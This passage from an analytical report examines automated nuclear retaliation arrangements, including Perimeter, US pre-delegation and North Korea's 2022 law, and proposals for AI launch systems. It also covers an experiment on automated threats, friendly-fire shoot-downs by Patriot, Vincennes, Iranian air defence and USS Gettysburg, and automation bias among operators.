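Blair presumed in 1993 that some form of pre-delegation remained in effect, and unnamed sources told the Los Angeles Times much the same during the Clinton administration. In 2012, Burr wrote that whether pre-delegation had survived was still not on the public record. Plans to keep a successor to the president alive and in contact may have replaced it.

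### North Korea's automatic strike

North Korea wrote its order to retaliate into a law, which its parliament passed unanimously on 8 September 2022, according to IFANS's *DPRK’s Law on the Nuclear Forces Policy*. The law gives the country's leader, Kim Jong Un, sole authority over nuclear weapons. But it also requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", under a plan decided in advance, if an attack endangers the nuclear command system, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*. 19FortyFive considers this clause the most important addition to the previous nuclear law, from 2013.

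The clause responds to North Korea's fear of a strike on its leadership, which South Korea and the United States have rehearsed. The Arms Control Association reads the law as a warning that killing Kim would not neutralise his weapons.

The law's trigger is much looser than the Soviet one. It requires only that the command system be in danger, whereas the Soviet reserve post had to both lose contact with the leadership and detect nuclear explosions. SpaceWar reports that the law also permits nuclear use after a non-nuclear attack on the leadership or the nuclear command. In a conventional war, an air raid on ordinary military communications could look like the start of such an attack.

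The wording of the North Korean law does not show whether any machinery for automatic retaliation exists. "Automatically" may mean that officers have orders to fire, or it may be only a threat. Analysts quoted in Lincoln Daily News' *New N.Korea law outlines nuclear weapons use* warned that if Kim gave lower commanders launch authority in a crisis, the risk of a catastrophic miscalculation could grow.

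| Arrangement | Trigger | Who judges that it has been met | Whether anyone can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet reserve command post | Preliminary command, nuclear explosions at home, and lost contact with the leadership and General Staff | Sensors and a small crew, whose freedom to refuse is unknown | Probably, if contact returns before the order goes out; no known way afterwards |
| American pre-delegation | An attack on the United States with the president dead or out of reach | A senior commander | The commander can hold back, and crews can recall bombers but not missiles |
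| North Korea's 2022 law | An attack that endangers the nuclear command system | Not publicly known | Not publicly known |

### Why such orders might make leaders more patient

One argument for these orders is that they deter a strike on the leadership, because killing the leaders no longer prevents retaliation. The other is that they relieve the pressure on leaders to launch early. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes a 2009 Wired article in which Yarynich and another source, Zheleznyakov, said that Perimeter guaranteed Moscow could hit back, and so would "cool down all these hotheads" who might otherwise launch too early in a crisis. They said it was never meant as a traditional doomsday machine.

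Suppose a leader counts losing the ability to retaliate as four times as bad as a wrongful launch. The threshold formula again gives 20%. If a reserve post offers a 75% chance that retaliation will happen anyway, the expected loss from waiting falls to a quarter of what it was. It then equals the loss from a wrongful launch, and the threshold rises to 50%. These numbers are invented, and many people would rate a wrongful launch as far worse, but the reserve post raises the threshold whatever the numbers.

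A secret system can still make leaders more patient, but it cannot deter an enemy who does not know about it. Podvig found that the Soviet Union made no attempt to explain its command procedures to the United States, so Perimeter can have done little to deter an American strike while it stayed secret. Belyakov's proposal to notify the adversary would have solved this problem, and North Korea avoided it by publishing its law.

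It is also uncertain how much Perimeter increased Soviet leaders' willingness to wait before launching. Soviet planners had considered and rejected launch on warning as their main option in the late 1960s, well before the system existed. The claim that Perimeter calmed anyone rests on the recollections of people connected with it.

### The proposal for an American "dead hand"

In 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in the online magazine War on the Rocks that the United States might need its own "automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". As Schwartz and Horowitz summarise their reasoning, hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones shorten the time for a response, so a first strike might cripple American command and control before anyone could order retaliation.

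Whether the United States needs an automated retaliation system depends on what a first strike could destroy. Chambers and colleagues, in their study for Congress, judged American forces highly survivable, which weakens the case for one. But surviving submarines are of little use if nobody can send them an order, and Lowther and McGiffin were worried about this loss of command. The older remedy is pre-delegation, which authorises officers in advance to order retaliation. An automated system would improve on this only if the attack also killed or cut off those officers, or left them too little time to act. With it, the United States would lose those officers' ability to notice that an attack was small, accidental or not nuclear.

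Automation appeals more to states with more to fear from a first strike. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that it might attract weaker states that are losing ground. According to a discussion in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States does not.

Critics of automated launch also doubt that it could be reliable. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that there is very little data on nuclear war to train such a system on. A Soviet computer program called VRYAN, which estimated the risk of an American first strike, gave biased results because its operators fed it mainly information that confirmed their fears. Hacking is another danger. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games in which many players chose to attack an opponent's nuclear command system through a flaw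 in its software. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups that could exploit such a flaw went on to launch a nuclear attack.

Most analysts who favour more AI in nuclear forces still would not let it make the launch decision. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, who think AI could improve early warning, insist that accountable people decide on any nuclear use. Michael Depp and Paul Scharre, writing in War on the Rocks in 2024, wanted the United States to set out its own policy more clearly and press for a broad international agreement.

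### An experiment on automated threats

Perimeter and the Lowther–McGiffin proposal are meant for retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, warn that a government could use the same technology for aggression, by seizing territory and then announcing that a computer will launch nuclear weapons if anyone intervenes. A leader who makes such a threat may be bluffing, since carrying it out would invite nuclear retaliation. A computer does not factor in that risk unless somebody programs it to. Schelling compared this kind of commitment to throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken.

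Three survey experiments in Britain tested the idea. The scenario is set in 2030, after Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. All respondents first read a vague warning from President Putin against using missiles or strike aircraft. They then read a version of a second threat, in which he says he will fire at least one nuclear weapon at the first sign that NATO has used missiles or strike aircraft. In the human version, Putin keeps control of the decision. In the automated version, an AI system launches if Russia's early-warning systems detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Respondents who read this version are also told that British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed that the system is on.

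The first study, in September 2023, had 800 members of the public, about half of whom read each version. The second, in February 2024, had about 1,060 and used milder wording that left out the statement that a computer would make the final decision. The third, in October 2024, had 117 members of parliament, who read both versions in random order.

| Automated threat compared with human threat | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | Members of parliament, 2024 |
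|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | 0.6 points higher, not significant |
| Willingness to back down | Higher | Higher, but not significant | Higher; support for defying the threat about 9 points lower |
| Estimated chance of accidental nuclear use | 13 points higher | Higher | 1.6 points higher, not significant |

In the first study, 20% of those who read the automated version strongly opposed defying Putin, compared with 10.9% of those who read the human version. Automated threats were more credible to the public and made members of parliament more willing to back down, but only the first study clearly found both effects in the same people.

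Automation made the politicians more cautious even though it didn't make them think a nuclear strike was more likely. They put the chance at 38.5% for the human threat and 39.1% for the automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimate when a computer was in charge, because nobody can bargain with it. The politicians may also have thought that they could justify a retreat to voters more easily if they could point to an unprecedented machine.

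Whether a threat was explicit mattered at least as much as whether it was automated. In the first study, 35% of the public thought a nuclear strike was likely after the vague warning, compared with 56% after an explicit threat of either kind. Explicit threats also had a drawback for Russia, because they increased public support for military spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament.

In *Delegating Destruction*, the journal version, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) describe the evidence from the three studies as "somewhat inconsistent". Other reasons for caution are that a survey has none of the pressure of a crisis and that the 117 politicians were a small sample from one country. Respondents were also reliably told that the system was on. A real government would have to prove that to its enemies, which is hard to do with software without also showing them how to disable it.

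### The price of a false trigger

If a machine controls the launch and nobody can override it, people can't stop a mistaken launch any more than a justified one. Suppose a leader would carry out a nuclear threat 40% of the time if the enemy really crossed the line, but only 2% of the time on a false alarm, because advisers would usually catch the error. The machine would launch every time in both cases. Handing it the decision therefore makes a launch 2.5 times as likely when the enemy crosses the line and 50 times as likely on a false alarm. If the chance of a false alarm during the crisis is 1%, the chance of a mistaken launch rises from 0.02% to 1%.

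The politicians in the experiment did not see the automated threat as certain to be carried out. Their estimates imply that Russia would have accepted all of this extra risk for a gain of less than one percentage point in credibility, though the politicians would also have been somewhat more reluctant to intervene.

An override would bring back the chance to catch a mistake. But it would also let the leader back out, and an enemy who knew about it could treat the threat as another bluff.

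Fear of an accident may persuade the other side's government to back down, which is the purpose of the threat. But a government that expects a nuclear strike even if it does not cross the line has less to lose by attacking first. In Ellsberg's terms, the perceived probability of being struck moves closer to the critical risk.

The purpose of a threat also affects how reliable the evidence for carrying it out can be. An order to retaliate for a nuclear attack can wait for nuclear explosions, which are much harder to misidentify than a radar track. American planners recognised this as early as 1960. Burr (2001), in *Launch on Warning*, describes a National Security Council paper that expressed doubt about ever firing missiles on warning alone, since nobody could recall them, and called instead for a reliable alarm that would report actual hits. But carrying out a threat to fire at the first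 sign of strike aircraft means relying on an early-warning system's classification of an aircraft, with no time set aside to check it.

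## The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

In the spring of 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three people aboard. In both cases the computer had reported an incoming missile. The batteries had no assigned role against aircraft, but they had standing authority to fire on certain missiles, so that report alone was enough to start the process that led to each launch. A crew can order an interceptor to destroy itself in flight, but only in the seconds before it hits.

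### From radar track to launch

A Patriot battery has a radar, up to eight launchers and a control station where two operators sit side by side in a truck-mounted shelter. Several batteries answer to a battalion command centre, where an officer called the tactical director oversees their engagements. According to *Patriot Air Defense System*, a chapter of a U.S. Army field manual, the radar detects, classifies, identifies and tracks an object, and the battery's computer assesses the track as unknown, friendly or hostile. A hostile assessment may then lead to a launch command.

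Patriot's computer does not fully separate classification (what an object is) from identification (whose side it is on). The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the inquiry into the Tornado's loss, explains that the system recognises hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. This criterion is reasonable because enemy missiles do not answer IFF queries, but it means that an aircraft with a broken IFF set lacks proof that it is friendly and also meets one more of the criteria for a missile.

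The computer then works out which hostile tracks are threats and in what order to engage them. The U.S. Army's 1997 manual *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* describes what happens next in each engagement mode. In semi-automatic mode, the computer waits for an operator's command to fire, so the operator is in the loop. In automatic mode, it carries out the engagement unless an operator overrides it, so the operator is on the loop. A 1987 U.S. Army manual lists identification as a separate setting, either automatic or manual, so a crew can let the computer label the tracks and still keep the decision to fire.

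The 1997 manual also describes three ways to stop an engagement with an individual target. "Engage hold" forbids automatic launches against it, "cease fire" stops the engagement but leaves interceptors already in the air alone, and "hold fire" destroys those as well. Another setting controls how freely the whole battery may shoot:

- Under "weapons free", it may fire at anything not positively identified as friendly.
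- Under "weapons tight", it may fire only at targets identified as hostile.
- Under "weapons hold", it may fire only on a formal order or in self-defence.

Even the strictest setting leaves the crew's authority to defend themselves in place.

Hawley (2017), an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, recalls in *Patriot Wars* that one of the contractor's engineers told him they had adapted the automatic mode's engagement logic from Safeguard. Safeguard was an American missile-defence system of the 1970s, built to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Once its operators had permission to start, the computer controlled most of the engagement. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are many more objects to confuse with one another. When the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, it advised operators not to use the automatic mode.

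In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews switched to automatic mode to engage Iraqi Scud missiles. Hawley accepts that they needed a high level of automation, because intercepting a ballistic missile is too complex and too quick for an operator to control each step. But he objects that the automatic mode was close to all or nothing, with few points at which operators could influence the computer's actions.

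### How a Tornado became a missile

Late on 22 March 2003, Tornado ZG710 was the second of two British aircraft returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew nearby was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, Patriot's role in the war was to defend against those missiles. Patriot had no air-defence role, but it could fire on anti-radiation missiles in self-defence.

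As Tornado ZG710 began its descent, its flight profile met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the Patriot crew's screen showed one coming straight at them. They queried the track by IFF and got no answer. The self-defence rule now applied, so they could fire without anyone's permission. Their interceptor hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet and killed the pilot and navigator. If the computer had labelled the Tornado an unknown aircraft, the event would presumably have gone to the air operations centre in Saudi Arabia, which had tactical control of all air defence.

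The rules allowed the crew to fire but, according to the Ministry of Defence, did not require them to. The inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide, and that if they had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the system would probably have stopped classifying it as a missile. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, which can save a crew's lives when a real anti-radiation missile is approaching.

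It is unclear how long the crew could safely have waited. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's efforts to design the system around its operators, puts the time for the Tornado decision at less than ten seconds. The inquiry's one minute and Hawley's ten seconds may start from different moments, perhaps the first appearance of the track and the point at which the crew had to commit. The inquiry's figure is probably the better one for the whole decision, because the inquiry had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder, whereas Hawley mentions the ten seconds in passing.

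The label came from a threshold set long before the war. Its criteria were very broad because programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. Such broad criteria could also fit a friendly aircraft on an ordinary approach to land. ZG710 was following the published speeds and heights for a return to its base, but those procedures did not take account of where the Patriot batteries were.

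Identification friend or foe (IFF) was meant to prevent this mistake, but it failed on both sides. Ground crew tested the Tornado's encrypted mode, Mode 4, before the engines started, and it worked. But the inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. There was a procedure for flying home without IFF, but the crew could use it only if they knew theirs had failed.

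The battery could query Mode 4 but had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, the simpler unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft were using. The inquiry concluded that this made the accident more likely. But the codes would not have helped if the power failure had disabled the Tornado's whole IFF set.

The battery may have lacked the codes because it was isolated. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew could contact battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The crew also could not see the wider air picture, on which they might have recognised a friendly aircraft without IFF.

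American and British officials explained the loss differently. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central Command blamed the Tornado's IFF for the misidentification and found that the Patriot crew had followed the existing rules and had not been negligent. In a written statement to the UK Parliament (2004), a British minister cited the IFF failure, but also the broad criteria and the weak rules of engagement. The two explanations are compatible. Because the Patriot crew had followed the rules, better compliance would not have prevented the two allied deaths.

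### The second look

Patriot crews had been seeing false missile tracks on their screens since before the invasion. In *Blue On Blue*, Riggs (2004) describes his time as a television reporter embedded with a Patriot battalion in Kuwait. The battalion's screens showed false tracks and sometimes displayed friendly aircraft as ballistic missiles. Once, an employee of Raytheon, the manufacturer, threw open the door of the command post and shouted at the soldiers not to shoot. They told Riggs they had nearly brought down a Navy F-18. An internal Army report later found that a battery in Jordan had also seen false tracks before the war, and that nobody had told the units in Kuwait that were supporting the Marines.

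After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a chance to recheck targets before the system fired. According to Hawley, they had batteries put their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode and keep preparing engagements, but no interceptor could launch until someone made a launcher ready. The response to a hostile track therefore depended on both the computer's mode and the launchers' status.

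| Engagement mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No launch | The computer waits for an operator's command |
| Automatic | No launch | The computer fires unless an operator stops it |

Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk* after a bombing raid near Karbala, in central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's account. One Patriot battery reported an Iraqi missile to the battalion's command centre, which designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery, nearer the front, also reported a missile and concluded that it and the troops it was defending were the target. Each report made the operators at all three posts more confident that they were tracking a missile.

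The agreement between the two Patriot batteries was weaker evidence than it seemed. They used the same kind of radar and similar software, so their agreement did not count as dual phenomenology, and Patriot radars had been producing false missile tracks for weeks.

The tactical director then ordered the second battery to bring its launchers to ready. Hawley writes that the director meant only to prepare for an engagement, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. In that mode, only the standby setting prevented a launch. Two interceptors launched immediately, and one or both destroyed White's aircraft.

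The standby order had restored human approval, but tied it to making the launchers ready, a step that sounds like preparation. Readying the launchers moved the battery from the left-hand column of the table to the right, which in the bottom row means a launch. If the consoles still had the controls described in the 1997 manual, the crew could have pressed "engage hold" for the suspect track and readied their launchers without firing at it. But they would have had to doubt that track in particular, whereas standby stopped every launch by default.

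Accounts differ on what the director ordered. The Washington Post reports that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a rewritten copy of a news report from the same week, quotes Central Command's summary. As quoted there, the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", and somebody violated the proper procedures for doing so, but the summary does not specify the violation. This wording fits Hawley's version better than the Post's paraphrase does, though a rewritten copy is a weak source for exact words.

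Accounts also differ on what the radars had detected. Central Command concluded that the operators had mistaken White's F/A-18 for a missile. Hawley, in 2017, described a false track caused by electromagnetic interference. The new PAC-3 interceptor has its own radar seeker and destroys its target by hitting it. In Hawley's account, the interceptors flew towards a missile that wasn't there, searched for it and found the F/A-18. Tighter criteria for classifying aircraft might have prevented a misidentification but would have done little about a false track. Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data recorders were working, so the question may never be settled.

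The best evidence for the value of checking flight data before firing comes from the same night. According to Riggs's Army sources, White's fellow pilot was still flying when a battery about 100 miles further south saw that aircraft's symbol change from unknown to ballistic missile. The battery had orders to launch, but it had more time because it was further back, and its officers held fire after examining the flight data, which would show whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. The crew near Karbala could have called up the same kind of data, but the interceptors launched before anyone checked. These accounts are anonymous, but they describe the same system producing the same kind of false label, and the battery with more time to decide did not fire.

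The Army's board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the engagement after the launch. Hawley thought this unfair. The board knew that the target was an American jet, while the crew's own system had shown a missile about to hit them. The crew also had very little time. According to the rewritten NBC report, White's father said that the missiles reached the aircraft in less than ten seconds. Central Command decided against disciplining anyone.

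### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's automation was poorly suited to this war. Over 30 days, batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board described this as a 4,000-to-1 ratio of friendly to enemy objects. With around 60 batteries deployed, it estimated that their radars could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare failure was likely to occur. This is the base-rate problem from the earlier sensor example.

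Two of the eleven engagements by American Patriot units were wrongful, a rate of 18% that Hawley called unacceptable. This rate measures how often crews were wrong when they fired. The system looks more reliable when the same two errors are set against 41,000 sorties, or roughly one for every 20,000 flights, which is closer to a pilot's risk on a single flight.

The counts of engagements vary because they answer different questions.

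| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 9 | Iraqi ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged |
| 11 | All engagements by American Patriot units, including the two allied aircraft |
| 22 | Patriot interceptors fired during the war |
| 23 | Iraqi missile launches that the Army documented |

The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) reports nine intercepts in nine engagements. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success. Both counts cover only ballistic missiles, so they exclude the aircraft. Hawley includes the aircraft and counts eleven engagements. The rewritten NBC report's figure of 22 interceptors averages two per engagement, which is consistent with the two fired at White.

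The nine-out-of-nine record also leaves out missiles that Patriot did not engage, as the Arms Control Association pointed out. *Patriot Hype Patriot Reality* (2003) reports that Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information started with the 23 launches and subtracted the nine intercepts, one missile that blew itself up and four others, which left nine. These nine were not necessarily failures, because the Defense Science Board says that Patriot engaged every missile that threatened an area it had orders to defend, so the rest may have been heading elsewhere. But a perfect record against the missiles engaged does not show how many Patriot could have stopped.

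The Defense Science Board still defended the automation for its intended purpose, writing that largely automatic operation, with operators trained to trust the software, "would be needed for heavy missile attacks". The arithmetic partly supports this. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles that needed intercepting instead of nine, and the batteries had still shot down two friendly aircraft, wrongful engagements would have been about 0.2% of the total. Requiring human approval for each shot would also have done far more harm, because operators could not have kept up. But more missiles would probably also have caused more confusion and more errors, so assuming only two wrongful shoot-downs is optimistic.

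Attacks on roughly that scale have since occurred. TWZ's *Army Downed More Than 1400 Iranian Missiles And Drones In Epic Fury* (2026) quotes an American officer as saying that the Army's air defenders neutralised more than 1,200 ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and drones during Operation Epic Fury. The mode that was wrong for Iraq in 2003 may be the only workable one in such a fight. A commander therefore has to match the mode to the traffic overhead, which can change during a war.

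### What the remedy cost

After the F/A-18's loss, the US Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot, withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. An Air Force controller now had to approve each shot. Batteries could therefore no longer launch on the basis of a label alone, as had happened when the Tornado's crew were killed.

The new rule also applied to real missiles. Hawley writes that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for a battery to ask permission, and that the decision in effect "took Patriot out of the fight". On 20 March, a battery had shot down the first Iraqi missile fired at Kuwait, and Army commanders credited the battery with protecting 4,000 soldiers and 100 helicopters at an assembly area, according to Riggs. Under the new rule, that crew would have needed a controller's permission before firing, and would have had to hold fire if no answer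 came in time.

That harm did not occur in 2003, because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to stop. Hawley calls this lucky. Taking the risk may also have been sensible, since by April commanders knew that friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered Iraqi missiles. But they were relying on a prediction of what Iraq would do next, and a single chemical warhead on a crowded base could have killed many more people than the two shoot-downs did.

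Some crews had already stopped trusting the system. Riggs's sources say that on the day after White's death, the crew of the battery that had shot him down saw fifteen ballistic missiles on their screen at once and lost contact with their command centre. They had authority to fire in that situation, so the Air Force's order had apparently not yet reached them. The battery's officers did not believe the display and did nothing. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft, in which case the crew's distrust prevented another disaster, but it would have been dangerous if even one had been a real missile.

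Other remedies addressed the misidentification of aircraft rather than the authority to fire on them. The British inquiry's reviewers recommended checking every aircraft's IFF by radio query after take-off, and altering the Tornado so that any IFF failure triggered a cockpit warning. The Defense Science Board wanted the Pentagon to repair Mode 4, which was well known to perform poorly in exercises, and to set up safe corridors for returning aircraft. It also recommended better links between Patriot and other air-defence systems, and more operator control over each engagement. These measures would leave a battery able to defend itself but take months or years to implement, whereas commanders can withdraw the authority to fire in a day.

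The Army also tried moving the decision to fire from the two operators in each battery's control station to a larger team at battalion level. Hawley watched the 2006 test of this arrangement, which included new software meant to correct the faults of 2003. The team had to show that it could judge tracks more accurately and still decide in time. Mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, remained "all-too-frequent" during the test. When Hawley wrote again in 2017, the Air Force still held the authority for every Patriot shot.

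## How well people check an alarm in the time they have

Commanders who remove a battery's authority to fire, or who send a doubtful event to an officer for review, rely on a person to judge the event better than the computer did. The earlier calculation of when a review is worthwhile assumed that reviewers are always right.

Real reviewers sometimes dismiss an attack and sometimes mistake a harmless event for one. Take the event with a 50% chance of being an attack, and assume again a loss of 1 for a wrongful response, 4 for a missed attack and 0.25 for the review. Firing immediately has an expected loss of 0.5. If reviewers never dismiss a real attack, a review has a lower expected loss only if they recognise more than half of the harmless events. If they dismiss 5% of real attacks, they must recognise more than 70% of the harmless events, and if they dismiss 12.5%, a review cannot do better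 than firing immediately. For the event with a 9% chance, the crew would hold fire without a review. To improve on that, even reviewers who never miss an attack must recognise more than about 88% of harmless events.

Nobody has measured these rates in combat, but official investigators have examined three cases in which people decided to fire interceptors at an aircraft that was no threat. Once an interceptor hits, the damage can't be undone.

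### Iran Air flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used. About seven minutes later the cruiser shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. According to the US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, the captain had less than four minutes between hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

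The crew first labelled the track "unknown, assumed enemy". Then an operator reported an IFF code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and others began calling the aircraft an F-14. As it came closer, they told the captain it was descending towards the ship.

The ship's own recordings contradicted the crew's reports, showing that the airliner was climbing and sending a civilian code. The investigators thought the operator might have left his IFF equipment pointed at the airfield, where it could have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. One officer warned the captain that the track might be a commercial flight. But the large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude, so he depended on what his crew called out. The investigators concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably led crew members to distort the data without realising it. The captain of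 a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had followed the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat.

The ship's Aegis combat system recorded the airliner's correct altitude and code, but it did not label the track an airliner. The crew had to work that out from separate readings in the middle of a gun battle. They also had a recent example of a missed attack, because an Iraqi aircraft had killed 37 sailors on the frigate USS Stark the year before. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the shootdown as a case in which Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its output, which makes the crew's task sound easier than it was.

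### Ukraine International Airlines flight 752

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air-defence unit near Tehran fired two missiles at a Boeing 737 bound for Kyiv and killed all 176 people on board. Iran had attacked American bases in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation. Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board explained in its 2021 final report that the unit had moved its launcher without realigning it, so its bearings were wrong by more than 100 degrees. The airliner was climbing away from the city's international airport but seemed to be approaching the capital from the south-west.

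In January 2020, an Iranian air defence operator classified Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 as a threat. Iranian commanders later said he had taken it for a cruise missile. He launched the first missile less than a minute after detecting the aircraft. There was strong evidence against his classification, since the aircraft was on a normal departure route and military controllers had cleared the flight. He tried to report the target to his command centre, which could have corrected him, but the message did not get through.

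His orders for that situation were to hold fire unless he had contact and a command to fire, but he launched anyway. The requirement existed only in the procedures, and nothing in the equipment prevented him from launching without meeting it.

This is Iran's account of its own forces, and it includes little about why the operator fired. In 2021, a Canadian government forensic team found no evidence of premeditation but criticised Iran for giving too little evidence to support its explanation.

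### USS Gettysburg

Unlike those two crews, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg apparently had enough time to check. The ship was in charge of air defence for the strike group of the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, which was fighting Houthi forces from Yemen in the Red Sea. Early on 22 December 2024, it fired a missile at each of two American F/A-18s returning to the carrier. The two men in the first jet ejected just before the missile hit, and the second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. The cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

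The crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* reports that the strike group had already shot down two such missiles and two attack drones that night, so the crew had reason to expect more. According to Marine Corps Times, people on the cruiser also believed all the friendly aircraft had landed, so the two jets first appeared as "unknown" tracks instead of "friendly" ones.

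Several systems that could have corrected the label were not working properly. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* lists repeated IFF failures and losses of Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and a radar plane overhead was also having problems. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the watch changed while the jets were returning, and that the new operators did not know about the IFF fault.

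That ignorance would have made a missing IFF reply look far more significant than it was. Suppose that a working system fails to get a reply from one friendly aircraft in 100, and that a missile never replies. Silence then multiplies the odds of a missile by 100. If a fault makes half of all friendly aircraft appear silent, silence only doubles the odds. Operators unaware of such a fault would give the silence 50 times too much weight.

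Yet the investigators also found "multiple data points" that should have shown the jets were friendly, according to The Washington Times. Published accounts do not give the time between the label and the first launch, but the investigators concluded that people across the strike group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*.

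The investigators blamed the captain most. They wrote that he had "low situational awareness", that his team could not help him regain it, and that his decision was neither reasonable nor prudent. They also found that crew members at several levels relied too much on the ship's technology and failed to voice concerns (Breaking Defense, *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG*, 2025). The Navy calls the missing behaviour "forceful backup", meaning that people who see a mistake speak up and keep pressing until somebody deals with it.

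After the first launch, someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us", and the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly tracks where a missile was supposed to be. Marine Corps Times reports that the battle watch captain nevertheless gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The two missiles left the ship within about a minute of each other, so only an almost immediate order could have prevented the second launch, but the rest of the delay mattered for the third jet.

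U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a lack of joint training, cohesion and forceful backup as causes. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group and had rejoined it in the Red Sea about three days earlier. It had taken no part in planning that night's air strikes, though its captain was expected to recognise the aircraft flying them. He was surprised to learn that strike jets were now defending the ships, and called his superiors to say so.

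The Gettysburg investigators judged the captain's decision by the information he had at the time, unlike the Army board in the Patriot case, which Hawley criticised for hindsight. But the Navy redacted much of the Gettysburg report, so outsiders cannot check how clear that information was. The Navy also found the IFF problem on other ships and told reporters it had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, which suggests that the captain's judgement was only part of what went wrong.

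Official findings on friendly fire in the 2026 war with Iran do not yet explain what the people who fired saw on their displays or how long they had. US Central Command's (CENTCOM's) *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) confirms that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es in March, during Iranian air and missile attacks. All six crew members survived. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) quotes a preliminary CENTCOM assessment that an American pilot ejected from an F-16 in December because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". The full investigation is continuing.

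### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. It can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation (an error of commission) or to do nothing because no alert has sounded (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which people follow their own judgement over a system's advice even when they have evidence that the system is more reliable.

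A crew can trust one part of a system too much and another part too little at the same time, so the three cases do not divide neatly into too much trust and too little. The Gettysburg crew trusted their equipment too much, and the operator near Tehran apparently believed a misaligned display. People on the Vincennes disregarded correct readings, partly because they believed another reading, the military IFF code.

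Better equipment can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors from automation bias with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. An operator who has checked a thousand labels and found them all correct comes to see checking as wasted effort, and is out of the habit when a wrong label appears.

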